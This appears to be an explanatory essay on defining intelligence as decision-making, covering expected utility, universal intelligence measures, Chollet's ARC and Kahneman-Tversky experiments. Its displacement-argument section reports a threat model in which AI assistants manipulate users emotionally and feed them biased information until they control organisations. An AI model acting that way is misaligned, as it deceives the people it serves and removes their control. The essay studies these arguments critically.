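# Is Intelligence Decision-Making, and Does That View Support Fears of Superhuman AI?

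## What it means to say that intelligence is decision-making

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, intelligence usually means the ability to make good decisions. A person, an animal or a machine is intelligent to the extent that it chooses actions likely to achieve its objectives. This definition doesn't require consciousness, feeling or humanlike thought. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has defended this view for decades and used it to explain why very capable machines might be dangerous. Other writers argue from the same view that if machines decide much better than people do, people will hand them more and more decisions, until human judgement no longer determines what happens. How far these arguments succeed depends on what "a good decision" means and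 on how well people and machines actually choose.

### Russell's statement and its targets

Russell stated the view briefly in 2014, in the Edge.org discussion of a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The primary concern about advanced AI, he wrote, is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces the passage along with his definition of "quality" as the "expected outcome utility of actions taken". He presumed that the human designer would supply the utility function, which scores how good each outcome is.

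In *The Myth Of AI*, the talk that set off the exchange, Lanier (2014) argued that the idea of machines taking over is a religious story told in technical terms. He also argued that the danger comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, rather than from the machine's intelligence. If someone built cheap drones that fly around and kill people, it would make little difference whether disaffected teenagers or an AI program directed them. He therefore held that the actuator is the thing to control.

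Several commentators were sceptical too. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, quotes some of them. Lee Smolin could find nothing behind the worry except a prediction based on Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing hardware. Steven Pinker thought the pessimists were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, since a clever machine has no reason to want to depose its masters. Kevin Kelly wrote that, as far as he could tell, AIs had not yet made a decision that their creators regretted. (MIRI's answer to Kelly was the trading software that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital.)

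Russell thought most of this criticism addressed bad arguments. He agreed that neither Moore's law nor the idea of a machine spontaneously becoming conscious and malevolent was much reason to worry. His own concern required only a machine that makes good decisions. Mainstream AI research had always aimed to build such machines, and it received billions of dollars a year in funding. He added that a capable decision-maker connected to the internet could reach most of the world's infrastructure, which bears on Lanier's point about actuators.

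Pinker's definition of intelligence is close to Russell's. Pinker called it the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal, and he considered the goal separate from the intelligence. The two men could agree on what intelligence is and still disagree about whether a highly intelligent machine with badly specified objectives would be dangerous.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) also support this definition. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, they described the field's criterion for intelligence as "the ability to make good decisions, plans, or inferences". An open letter based on their article drew nearly 7,000 signatures, but signing meant supporting the research priorities, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many people accept the definition.

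### Expected utility

The idea behind "quality" is much older than computers. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld brought in uncertainty: average the values of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability, and choose the action with the highest average. Daniel Bernoulli, in the eighteenth, replaced money with utility, an internal measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person concerned. In modern notation, the expected utility of an action *a* is

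EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and u(*o*) is its value.

In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the rule a foundation by listing conditions that a rational agent's preferences should meet. One condition is transitivity, which means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. They proved that an agent whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't specify which function, so a miser and a philanthropist can both meet the conditions.

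A medical example shows how the rule works. A patient has a disease with probability 0.2. If untreated, the disease causes a loss of 100, in a unit that combines money, pain and lost time. Treatment cures the disease but causes a loss of 10, and the patient has to choose before anyone can tell whether the disease is present.

| | Disease present (0.2) | Disease absent (0.8) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
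| Treat | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not treat | 100 | 0 | 20 |

Treating is the better decision because its expected loss is 10 lower. Yet four out of five patients who refuse treatment will turn out to be healthy, lose nothing, and finish ahead of everyone who accepted it. These patients were lucky, and refusing was still a bad choice. Likewise, a patient who accepts treatment and turns out never to have had the disease made a good choice, despite losing 10 unnecessarily. The quality of a decision depends on what the patient could have known when making it, so a single outcome is weak evidence of that quality. The difference is clearer over a thousand patients, who would lose about 20,000 in total by refusing treatment and 10,000 by accepting it.

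Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best available choice would have yielded. Judged by expected outcomes, refusing has a regret of 10 and treating has none. One can also measure regret in hindsight, by comparing each choice with that of a patient who knew whether they were ill and took the treatment only if they were. A patient who refuses and is ill then loses 90 more than necessary, and one who is treated but healthy loses 10. Averaged over the probabilities, hindsight regret is 18 for refusing and 8 for treating. Even the best decision leaves an average regret of 8, because the patient has to choose without knowing whether they are ill.

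This matters for any claim that people could decide better. The patient who refuses can save 10 by using the same forecast properly. Saving the other 8 takes more information, and lacking it is a fault in the patient's decision only if it was available. Someone who ignored a cheap and reliable test for the disease made a worse decision than someone who had no test to take.

### Judgements of fact and judgements of value

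Now suppose the treatment carries a loss of 30 instead of 10, perhaps because its side effects are unpleasant. The expected loss without treatment is still 20, so the better decision is to refuse, even though the forecast is still 0.2. In general, the patient should accept treatment when the probability of disease is higher than the loss from treatment divided by the loss from the disease. That threshold is 0.1 when the loss from treatment is 10 and 0.3 when it is 30. The forecast lies between the two thresholds, so the better decision changes.

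The 0.2 is a judgement of fact, and evidence can show it to be wrong. If half of all such patients turn out to be ill, the estimate was too low. How bad the treatment and the illness would be is at bottom a judgement of value, about what matters and how much. A price list gives the treatment's price, and medical records can show how often it causes nausea, but neither can determine how many days of nausea are as bad as a month of illness. Two patients who accept the same forecast but weigh the side effects differently can make opposite choices without either being mistaken.

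A patient might rate the harm of treatment at 10 and the harm of untreated disease at 100, but believe, against the evidence, that the probability of disease is only 0.05. The expected harm of refusing treatment would then seem to be 5, so the patient would refuse. This would be an error, but an observer couldn't distinguish it from the refusal of a patient who estimated the probability correctly and dreaded the side effects. Anyone who wants to score human decisions therefore has to know, or assume, what people were trying to achieve. Games are convenient partly because their rules define winning.

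Russell drew a similar distinction in his answer to Edge's 2015 question, writing that "Being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions." A machine gets better at making decisions when it predicts more accurately and searches more effectively for the action that maximises a given utility function. Whether the decisions themselves are better also depends on the function. AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating that function as someone else's responsibility, whereas we expect a human being to learn both how the world works and what is desirable. Read this way, the "high-quality decisions" of the 2014 statement are high in quality by the machine's own utility function, but might be terrible by anyone else's.

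### The displacement argument

The case that good decision-making will push people aside has its clearest statement in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024 ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It starts from cars. Human control of a car may soon become a disadvantage, and rare, and the same could happen wherever people now use their judgement. In slightly reworded form, the steps are these:

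1. AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore allocate most decisions to AI systems, at least where competence matters.
3. AI systems can often also take decisions that nobody gave them, because their superior decision-making lets them manipulate situations.
4. With AI systems making most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad according to human values.

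Competition is one reason to expect people to hand decisions to machines. In an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), Russell imagined shareholders saying it is time to get rid of their chief executive because competitors have already replaced theirs with an AI that is more rational and knows more. In his scenario, the AI has read every news feed in the world, answered a thousand emails in its first three seconds and is managing hundreds of activities at once. Russell said economic forces would push out one chief executive after another, although he allowed that a society could pass a rule reserving such jobs for people.

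The step about decisions nobody gave away has a different mechanism. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who describes AI assistants that feed their users biased information and manipulate them emotionally, and so collect responsibility until they are in effective control of large organisations. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra's comparison with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no adult ally, and interviews, work trials and references will not reveal which applicants are honest and which are merely good at seeming so. Cotra's child hands over control voluntarily, and may still lose it for good. (The page is careful about these witnesses: Young puts his average confidence that they would endorse this use of their words at 80 percent.)

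A public quarrel in November 2026 concerned how these steps connect. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observed that Amodei's comments separate whether machines should govern people from whether people should let machines do more of the work, analysis and deciding. According to the displacement argument, this separation does not last, because enough ordinary delegation adds up to government by machines, whether or not anyone chose it.

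The argument, as AI Impacts presents it, has an unstated premise that human decisions leave much room for improvement. The usual word for this room is headroom, the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Without much headroom, nothing could be much more competent than humans. Two sensible adults always draw at noughts and crosses, and no machine could do better against them. In the medical example, if a patient already accepts the treatment at a cost of 10, a machine could improve only the forecast.

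Russell has given general reasons to expect some headroom above human performance. *Defining Intelligence* (2017) points out that people cannot find the utility-maximising move even on a chessboard, which is a tiny and fully visible piece of the world. There is also no reason to assume that evolution found the best way to configure a brain, and in *If We Succeed* Russell asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms can outperform one. These arguments suggest that headroom exists but not how much, and the amount surely differs from task to task, as do the abilities of machines. Russell himself rejects a single scale of intelligence, because a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program.

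AI Impacts mentions two variants of the argument that depend less on this premise, in which machines win because they are cheap or fast. A program that decides exactly as well as a loan officer, at a thousandth of the cost, might still take over the loan officer's decisions. AI Impacts also records an objection to the argument's later steps, that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them.

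### What could test each step

The only way to test a definition of intelligence is to state it exactly and check whether it gives sensible results in particular cases, because no experiment can confirm it.

Headroom, meaning how much better than people an ideal decision-maker could do, is easier to measure. In laboratory gambles and some games, researchers can calculate the best choice and compare it with what people do. For real decisions, they can check records to see whether a better option was available at the time. Forecasting contests test judgements of fact separately from other parts of a decision. They can also give some idea of how much of the future nobody manages to predict, which limits how far even an ideal decision-maker could improve on us.

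To find out whether machines are more competent than people, researchers have to give both the same tasks and score them against the same benchmark. The result holds for those tasks, but extending it to decisions in general requires a further argument.

Allocation is a claim about what people and institutions do, so tests of a machine's skill cannot settle it. The relevant evidence comes from observing whether people who have a machine's advice, or the option of letting it decide, follow it, overrule it or stop paying attention. Laws and liability rules also matter. For decisions that nobody handed over, the evidence would be tests that give an AI system an opportunity to exceed its authority or manipulate its users, and records of systems doing so in ordinary use.

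Nobody can yet observe a society in which machines make most of the decisions. Researchers can study smaller cases, such as a firm or a trade that has delegated nearly everything to machines, and whether the people there could still take decisions back when they wanted to. They would have to infer from those cases what would happen in a whole society.

The claim that the outcome would be bad depends on both facts and values. What AI systems would do with control is a factual question, and experiments on existing systems provide partial evidence about it. But people who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about how bad a given future would be, because that is a value judgement.

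## Definitions that measure intelligence by success at reaching goals

Russell's phrase "high-quality decisions" doesn't specify which decisions count, or how to rank two agents when each is better at different tasks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) count every task that a computer could simulate. They condensed about seventy earlier definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed this as a formula.

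### A score across all environments

An agent, written π, acts in an environment μ one step at a time. After each action it receives an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal, so a chess environment might pay 1 for a win and nothing for a loss. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

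where the sum runs over all the environments. K(μ) is an environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard this preference for simplicity as part of intelligence, so they built it into the measure.

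They also separate good choices from lucky ones, as in the medical example. In one of their stories, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying yes. By the thirteenth round any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive, but yes was still the intelligent answer given what the player knew.

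Scores on this measure depend heavily on breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because chess is only one of infinitely many environments, and a fairly complex one. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities 3 and 5. Their weights are 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−5) ≈ 0.031. Agent A is excellent in the first and poor in the second, while agent B is fair in the first and excellent in the second.

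| | Score in first | Score in second | Total if complexities are 3 and 5 | Total if complexities are 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.128 |

A is more intelligent in the first case and B in the second, although neither agent has changed. The complexities can swap because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A program describing chess is very short in a language with a built-in command for it.

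Legg and Hutter knew this. A standard theorem limits how much complexities can differ between two languages, because a program of fixed length can translate one into the other. But the measure uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of two bits changed each weight in the example by a factor of four, and ten bits would change it by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the language was simple.

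Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how bad the effect can be. They consider an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings no reward ever. In some languages, this environment has such a short description that it gets 99.9% of the total weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if its first action is the right one and below 0.001 if it isn't, whatever else it can do. Leike and Hutter use the same method to find languages in which an agent that does nothing scores as close to the maximum as one likes.

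Legg and Hutter's measure has a theoretical maximum, achieved by an agent called AIXI, which considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI's initial beliefs depend on the choice of a language, and a bad choice can make even this agent perform poorly. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI almost certain that departing from some arbitrary routine leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then keeps to the routine as long as it yields some reward, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct this belief. When predicting a string of bits, such an agent can be right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

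*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that adding deliberate exploration eases the second problem. Exploration doesn't help with the first, because it changes what an agent learns but doesn't affect which language an examiner should use to score it. Leike and Hutter call their own bad languages unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness.

Comparing agents without weighting the environments also fails. Under such a comparison, one agent is more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this sense across all computable environments, because for any behaviour, however foolish, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes the alternatives.

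I think this limits what the definition can show. Anyone who claims that machines decide better than people has to name the tasks and say how much each one matters. For the displacement argument, the natural choice is the set of decisions that people might hand over to machines, weighted by their consequences. Computing the score is a separate difficulty. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the exact value.

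### The best program for a given machine

AIXI would need unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter accept this because they think the definition of intelligence should not take resources into account. If a rat had human abilities, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Russell and Subramanian had taken a different view twelve years earlier, arguing in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that AI needed a standard that a real machine could meet.

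These definitions start from perfect rationality, which means taking the action with the highest expected utility at every moment. No real agent can do this outside trivial settings, because working out the best action takes time. A program could keep calculating until it finds what would have been the best action at the outset, but in chess that might take 10^50 times too long. Working out the ideal amount of calculation for each decision does not help much either, because that also takes calculation, often more than the original problem.

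Their solution is to optimise the program instead of the individual action. Each program *l* that a machine M can run has an expected utility V(*l*, M, E) over the environments E that it will face, and the program with the highest value is bounded-optimal for that machine. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of about 2^67,000,000 programs, a small fraction of which play legal chess. At least one of those chess programs must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, even if nobody knows which.

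For example, a mail-sorting machine has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. With Russell and Subramanian's numbers, one rule takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7 on average when it finishes in time, and a cruder rule takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5. The slower rule finishes in time for only 30% of letters, so it averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 per letter. The cruder rule finishes in time for half of them and averages 0.25, so a program that runs only the cruder rule does better than one that runs only the slower rule. On a machine twice as fast, the slower rule does better, averaging 0.455 to the cruder rule's 0.375.

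Whether a person decides badly therefore depends on the standard used. Someone who misses a move that a supercomputer would find may still be running the best program a brain can run, which is the idea behind "resource-rational" explanations of human error. But this wouldn't help a person competing with the supercomputer for a job, because an employer compares results and costs and has no reason to care how well each one uses its hardware.

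### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a looser definition in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent, however it works inside, and they divide this work into predicting what will happen and steering towards some outcomes over others. They compare intelligence to an engine, since a rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel both turn some other form of energy into motion despite having almost nothing in common inside.

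Prediction has an objective standard, but it takes care to choose the right scoring rule. Suppose a trainer rewards a program in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever happened, and one of two outcomes has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Reporting 100% scores 0.8 on average, so the program learns to exaggerate. If the score is instead the logarithm of the probability, reporting 80% gives the best average, and reporting 100% risks an infinite penalty. Other rules also make the true probability the best report, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether a forecaster treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two.

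Steering has no such standard, because what counts as steering well depends on the destination. Yudkowsky and Soares support the division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which leaves the choice of utility function open. As they read it, any agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern actually took the probabilities as given, and Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together in 1954, but the conclusion is the same.

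Their example of waste is Aesop's fox, which jumps for some grapes, misses, and decides that they were sour. If a rabbit offers to fetch the grapes for a small fee and the fox refuses, it has either wasted energy on the jump or passed up a bargain. Failing to get the grapes has distorted its prediction of how they taste.

This definition of intelligence rests on the earlier distinction between judgements of fact and judgements of value. That distinction explains why better predictors should come to agree with one another while better steerers need not. The definition also covers things that don't resemble a mind, such as the stock market, which predicts share prices better than almost any individual, and the chess program Stockfish, which steers a board towards checkmate better than any person. Some critics object that "steering" already builds agency into the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares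 don't mind if others define intelligence differently, but they deny that prediction and steering can be cleanly separated in practice, because a good predictor has to plan experiments and choose what to think about.

### A perfect player that learns nothing

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that definitions based on success measure the wrong thing. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Skill at a task is a product of intelligence, and the intelligence may belong to someone else, such as the engineer who wrote the program.

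A programmer can work through every position in noughts and crosses and store the best reply to each in a table. A program that follows the table never loses. Each of its choices has zero regret, so it is flawless by the standard of decision quality. If the rules change so that completing a row of three loses the game, a child adapts after hearing one sentence, but the program goes on completing rows even after a million defeats.

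Chollet's formula gives this program a score of zero. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

averaged over the ways its training might go and then over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how much of the solution the system still has to work out for itself, beyond what its training and initial design supply. For the stored table that is nothing, so the whole expression is zero. Suppose instead that two learners reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.8, each with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.3 units of experience and the other 0.7. Their scores are 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 and 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so the faster learner counts as twice as intelligent on that task.

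Training on more data can hide the same weakness that a stored table has. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its release to the public, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Legg and Hutter would agree about the noughts and crosses program, which would score very low on their measure for the same reason as Deep Blue. They disagree with Chollet about whether it matters how an agent got its abilities. Leike and Hutter observe that an agent could do well on the universal measure by storing what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period, because later rewards hardly count. That agent would be a gigantic version of the noughts and crosses table. Chollet also rejects a universal scale and thinks tests should use tasks within the range of human experience. People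 would then choose the tasks and their values openly, which avoids the problem of choosing a language.

Chollet's definition is awkward to apply to systems that have finished training and no longer learn. Their current learning efficiency is zero, but *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) argues that they still have some intelligence. A retired doctor who has stopped learning but still diagnoses well likewise seems intelligent in some ordinary sense. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence, but probably not the whole of it. Chollet himself says he is offering a useful definition, not the one true definition.

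He turned the definition into a set of puzzles called ARC, in which a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule connecting them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The test can also miss differences in efficiency if it records only correct answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

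The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) addresses that problem with small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Players must work out what counts as winning, and they score higher if they need fewer moves. Unlike bounded optimality, the score ignores how much computation a system uses, so a system can calculate for hours before each move without penalty.

### Deciding what is possible

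Every measure so far assumes that someone has laid out the possibilities. Dominitz and Manski, economists who study how to make decisions with incomplete data, argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised 2026) that laying out the possibilities is what demonstrates intelligence.

They welcome Legg and Hutter's aim of judging agents by their decisions in many environments, but reject the use of Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. A simple model may be easier to compute and may predict better from limited data, but they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real.

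In Dominitz and Manski's framework, a decision-maker has a set of available actions, a set of possible states of the world, and a measure of how good each action would be in each state. The decision-maker first discards dominated actions, but there is usually no single best way to choose among the rest. One can assign probabilities to the states and maximise expected utility, choose the action whose worst result is least bad ("maximin"), or choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest ("minimax regret"). Dominitz and Manski don't call any of these rules more intelligent than the others. They also don't count computing power as intelligence, since a calculator is better than people at arithmetic but isn't more intelligent than they are.

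They do count the ability to specify a realistic set of states. If someone is certain of something without good grounds, the set can be too small, and some options look dominated when they aren't. If someone ignores credible information, the set can be too large, and bad options aren't ruled out. They admit that "realistic" and "credible" are themselves vague.

Missing data is their test case. Suppose a council asks residents whether they want a swimming pool. Of those it asks, 70% answer, and 60% of those who answer say yes. The share of all residents who want the pool is

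0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × *g* = 0.42 + 0.3*g*,

where *g* is the share of non-respondents who want it. The survey contains no information about *g*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true share lies between 42% and 72%. Asking a million people instead of a thousand would give more precise values for the 70% and the 60%, but the interval would remain 30 points wide as long as 30% didn't answer.

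Most analysts get a single number by assuming that people who don't answer resemble those who do. That gives 60%, so if the council should build a pool whenever more than half want one, it seems clear that it should build. Suppose the benefit of building is the percentage in favour minus 50, and not building is worth zero.

| | Benefit if 42% want it | Benefit if 72% want it | Worst result | Largest regret |
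|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −8 | 22 | −8 | 8 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

Maximin now favours not building, and minimax regret favours building. Better information about the non-respondents might resolve the disagreement, but better calculation can't. Building is the wrong choice only if fewer than about 27% of the non-respondents want the pool. If a follow-up study gave good reason to think their support was within 10 points of the respondents' 60%, overall support would lie between 57% and 63%, so building would be the better choice. Dominitz and Manski recommend assumptions of this kind, which narrow the range of possible support without reducing it to a single figure.

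Real cases can be much worse. In an American election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Without assumptions about everyone else, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. The problem is deeper in medicine, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a treatment they didn't receive. Random assignment solves this in an ideal trial, but in real trials some patients drop out or don't take their assigned treatment. Anyone who judges a past decision against the option that was turned down has the same problem.

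Dominitz and Manski doubt that current AI will handle such problems better than people do. In the machine learning research they reviewed, researchers mostly deleted incomplete records or filled the gaps with invented values, assuming that the missing cases resembled the observed ones. They found nobody using the weaker assumptions that yield an interval. Many researchers believe that recording more facts about each person makes the usual assumption safe, but there is no general reason it should. Dominitz and Manski allow that companies may have unpublished methods, and that AI might someday find an approach people can't now imagine.

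The interval limits how much better than people a machine could do, because a machine with only the same survey could not know the true share either. The doubt about AI has weaker support. It rests on how researchers fill gaps in their data, and no test in the paper gives people and AI systems the same problem. A system that could suggest a cheap follow-up study, or notice why certain residents hadn't replied, would improve the council's decision through the same skill that the two economists describe.

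### How far intelligence is decision-making

Defining intelligence by decisions captures what a chess program, an investor and a fox have in common, and it gives researchers something to measure. The definition also covers Dominitz and Manski's view, because choosing from an unrealistic set of possibilities is a poor decision given what the decision-maker could have known.

Learning fits these definitions less well. An agent can make perfect decisions on a narrow, unchanging task without learning, as the noughts and crosses program shows. As tasks become more varied and less familiar, deciding well increasingly requires learning, because no lookup table of manageable size could cover them all. Deciding well is therefore good evidence of general intelligence only when the tasks are varied and new to the agent.

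None of these definitions measures the choice of goals. Even in ARC-AGI-3, where players have to discover the aim of each game, the aim is a fact about what the designers counted as winning. The definitions cover instrumental intelligence, so they leave out part of what someone means by "intelligence" if they include wisdom about what to want.

The displacement argument can hold despite most of these gaps, because its first step concerns competence at decisions and doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". If a bank replaces its loan officers with a fixed program, the program makes their decisions even though it cannot learn and so has no intelligence by Chollet's definition. This inability to learn matters when the economy changes and the program keeps approving the kinds of loans that used to be safe.

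## Laboratory studies of human choice

The displacement argument depends on the assumption that human decisions could be better. Laboratory experiments are well suited to testing this because the researcher sets the probabilities and prizes, and so knows which choice was better. The best-known experiments are by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two Israeli psychologists who began working together around 1969. Most of their results have survived later tests, but psychologists and philosophers still disagree about what they imply for human reason.

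### The classic experiments

In the most famous experiment, the wording of a choice changed people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

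Tversky and Kahneman explained these choices with prospect theory, in which people count gains and losses from a reference point that the wording can move, and each further life saved or lost makes less difference to them than the one before. Suppose the felt value of a number of lives grows as its 0.88th power, the exponent they later estimated for money. Saving 200 people then feels 38% as good as saving 600, so it seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600. Losing 400 people feels 70% as bad as losing 600, so it seems worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600.

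The two groups' answers conflict, but neither answer costs anything in expected lives, because every programme saves 200 people on average. Another experiment in the same article found an error with a price. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two choices to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students took the sure gain and the risky loss, and 73% chose exactly that combination. Only 3% chose the reverse, the risky gain with the sure loss. Adding up each pair gives these results:

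| Combination | 25% of the time | 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | win $240 | lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | win $250 | lose $750 |

The unpopular combination offers the same chances and is $10 better in both columns, so the popular one is a dominated option. Choosing it is a mistake whatever the students' attitude to risk. When 86 other people saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better combination.

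An earlier experiment, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973), tested judgements of fact. Participants read short descriptions of men and estimated the probability that each was an engineer. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 participants that the descriptions were drawn at random from a set describing 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the set described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. These proportions are called base rates.

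Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to calculate how much the two groups' answers should have differed. Under the rule, the starting odds that someone is an engineer are multiplied by a factor for how much better the description fits an engineer than a lawyer. Both groups read the same descriptions, so this factor cancels out when the groups are compared. The starting odds were 7 to 3 in one group and 3 to 7 in the other, and (7/3) ÷ (3/7) = 5.44, so the final odds should have differed by a factor of 5.44 for every description. If the right answer was 50% in the group with few engineers, it was about 84% in the other. The groups actually averaged 50% and 55%.

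The participants knew how to use base rates. When given no description of a man, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. They also read about Dick, who was 30, married, able and well liked by his colleagues, none of which indicates his profession. But this description led both groups to ignore the base rates and answer 50%.

The third classic is the conjunction error. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned against discrimination and nuclear power. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people answer a question about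 probability by judging resemblance, and that Linda resembles a feminist.

The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, so the two psychologists tried several ways of excluding this reading. When they changed the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57% still rated the second as more likely. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on an easier version of the test. Practising doctors did worse on a medical version, in which they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% ranked a rare symptom together with a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone. Afterwards, 60 of 62 doctors said they had understood that a patient with a listed symptom might have others too.

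One experiment avoided the word "probable" by asking people to bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The die was rolled 20 times, and a player won $25 if their chosen sequence appeared somewhere in the results. Two of the sequences on offer were red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer one can't appear without the shorter one, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer one, about the same share as among those who only imagined the bet.

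The shorter sequence appears in about 12.5% of games and the longer one in about 8.1%, so the bets are worth roughly $3.12 and $2.02. Choosing the longer one by mistake loses about a third of the better bet's value.

### How well the results have held up

In the 2010s, researchers repeated many famous psychology experiments and failed to get the same results. The main findings on risky choice have replicated better than most. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 article in which Kahneman and Tversky introduced prospect theory, with 4,098 people in 19 countries.

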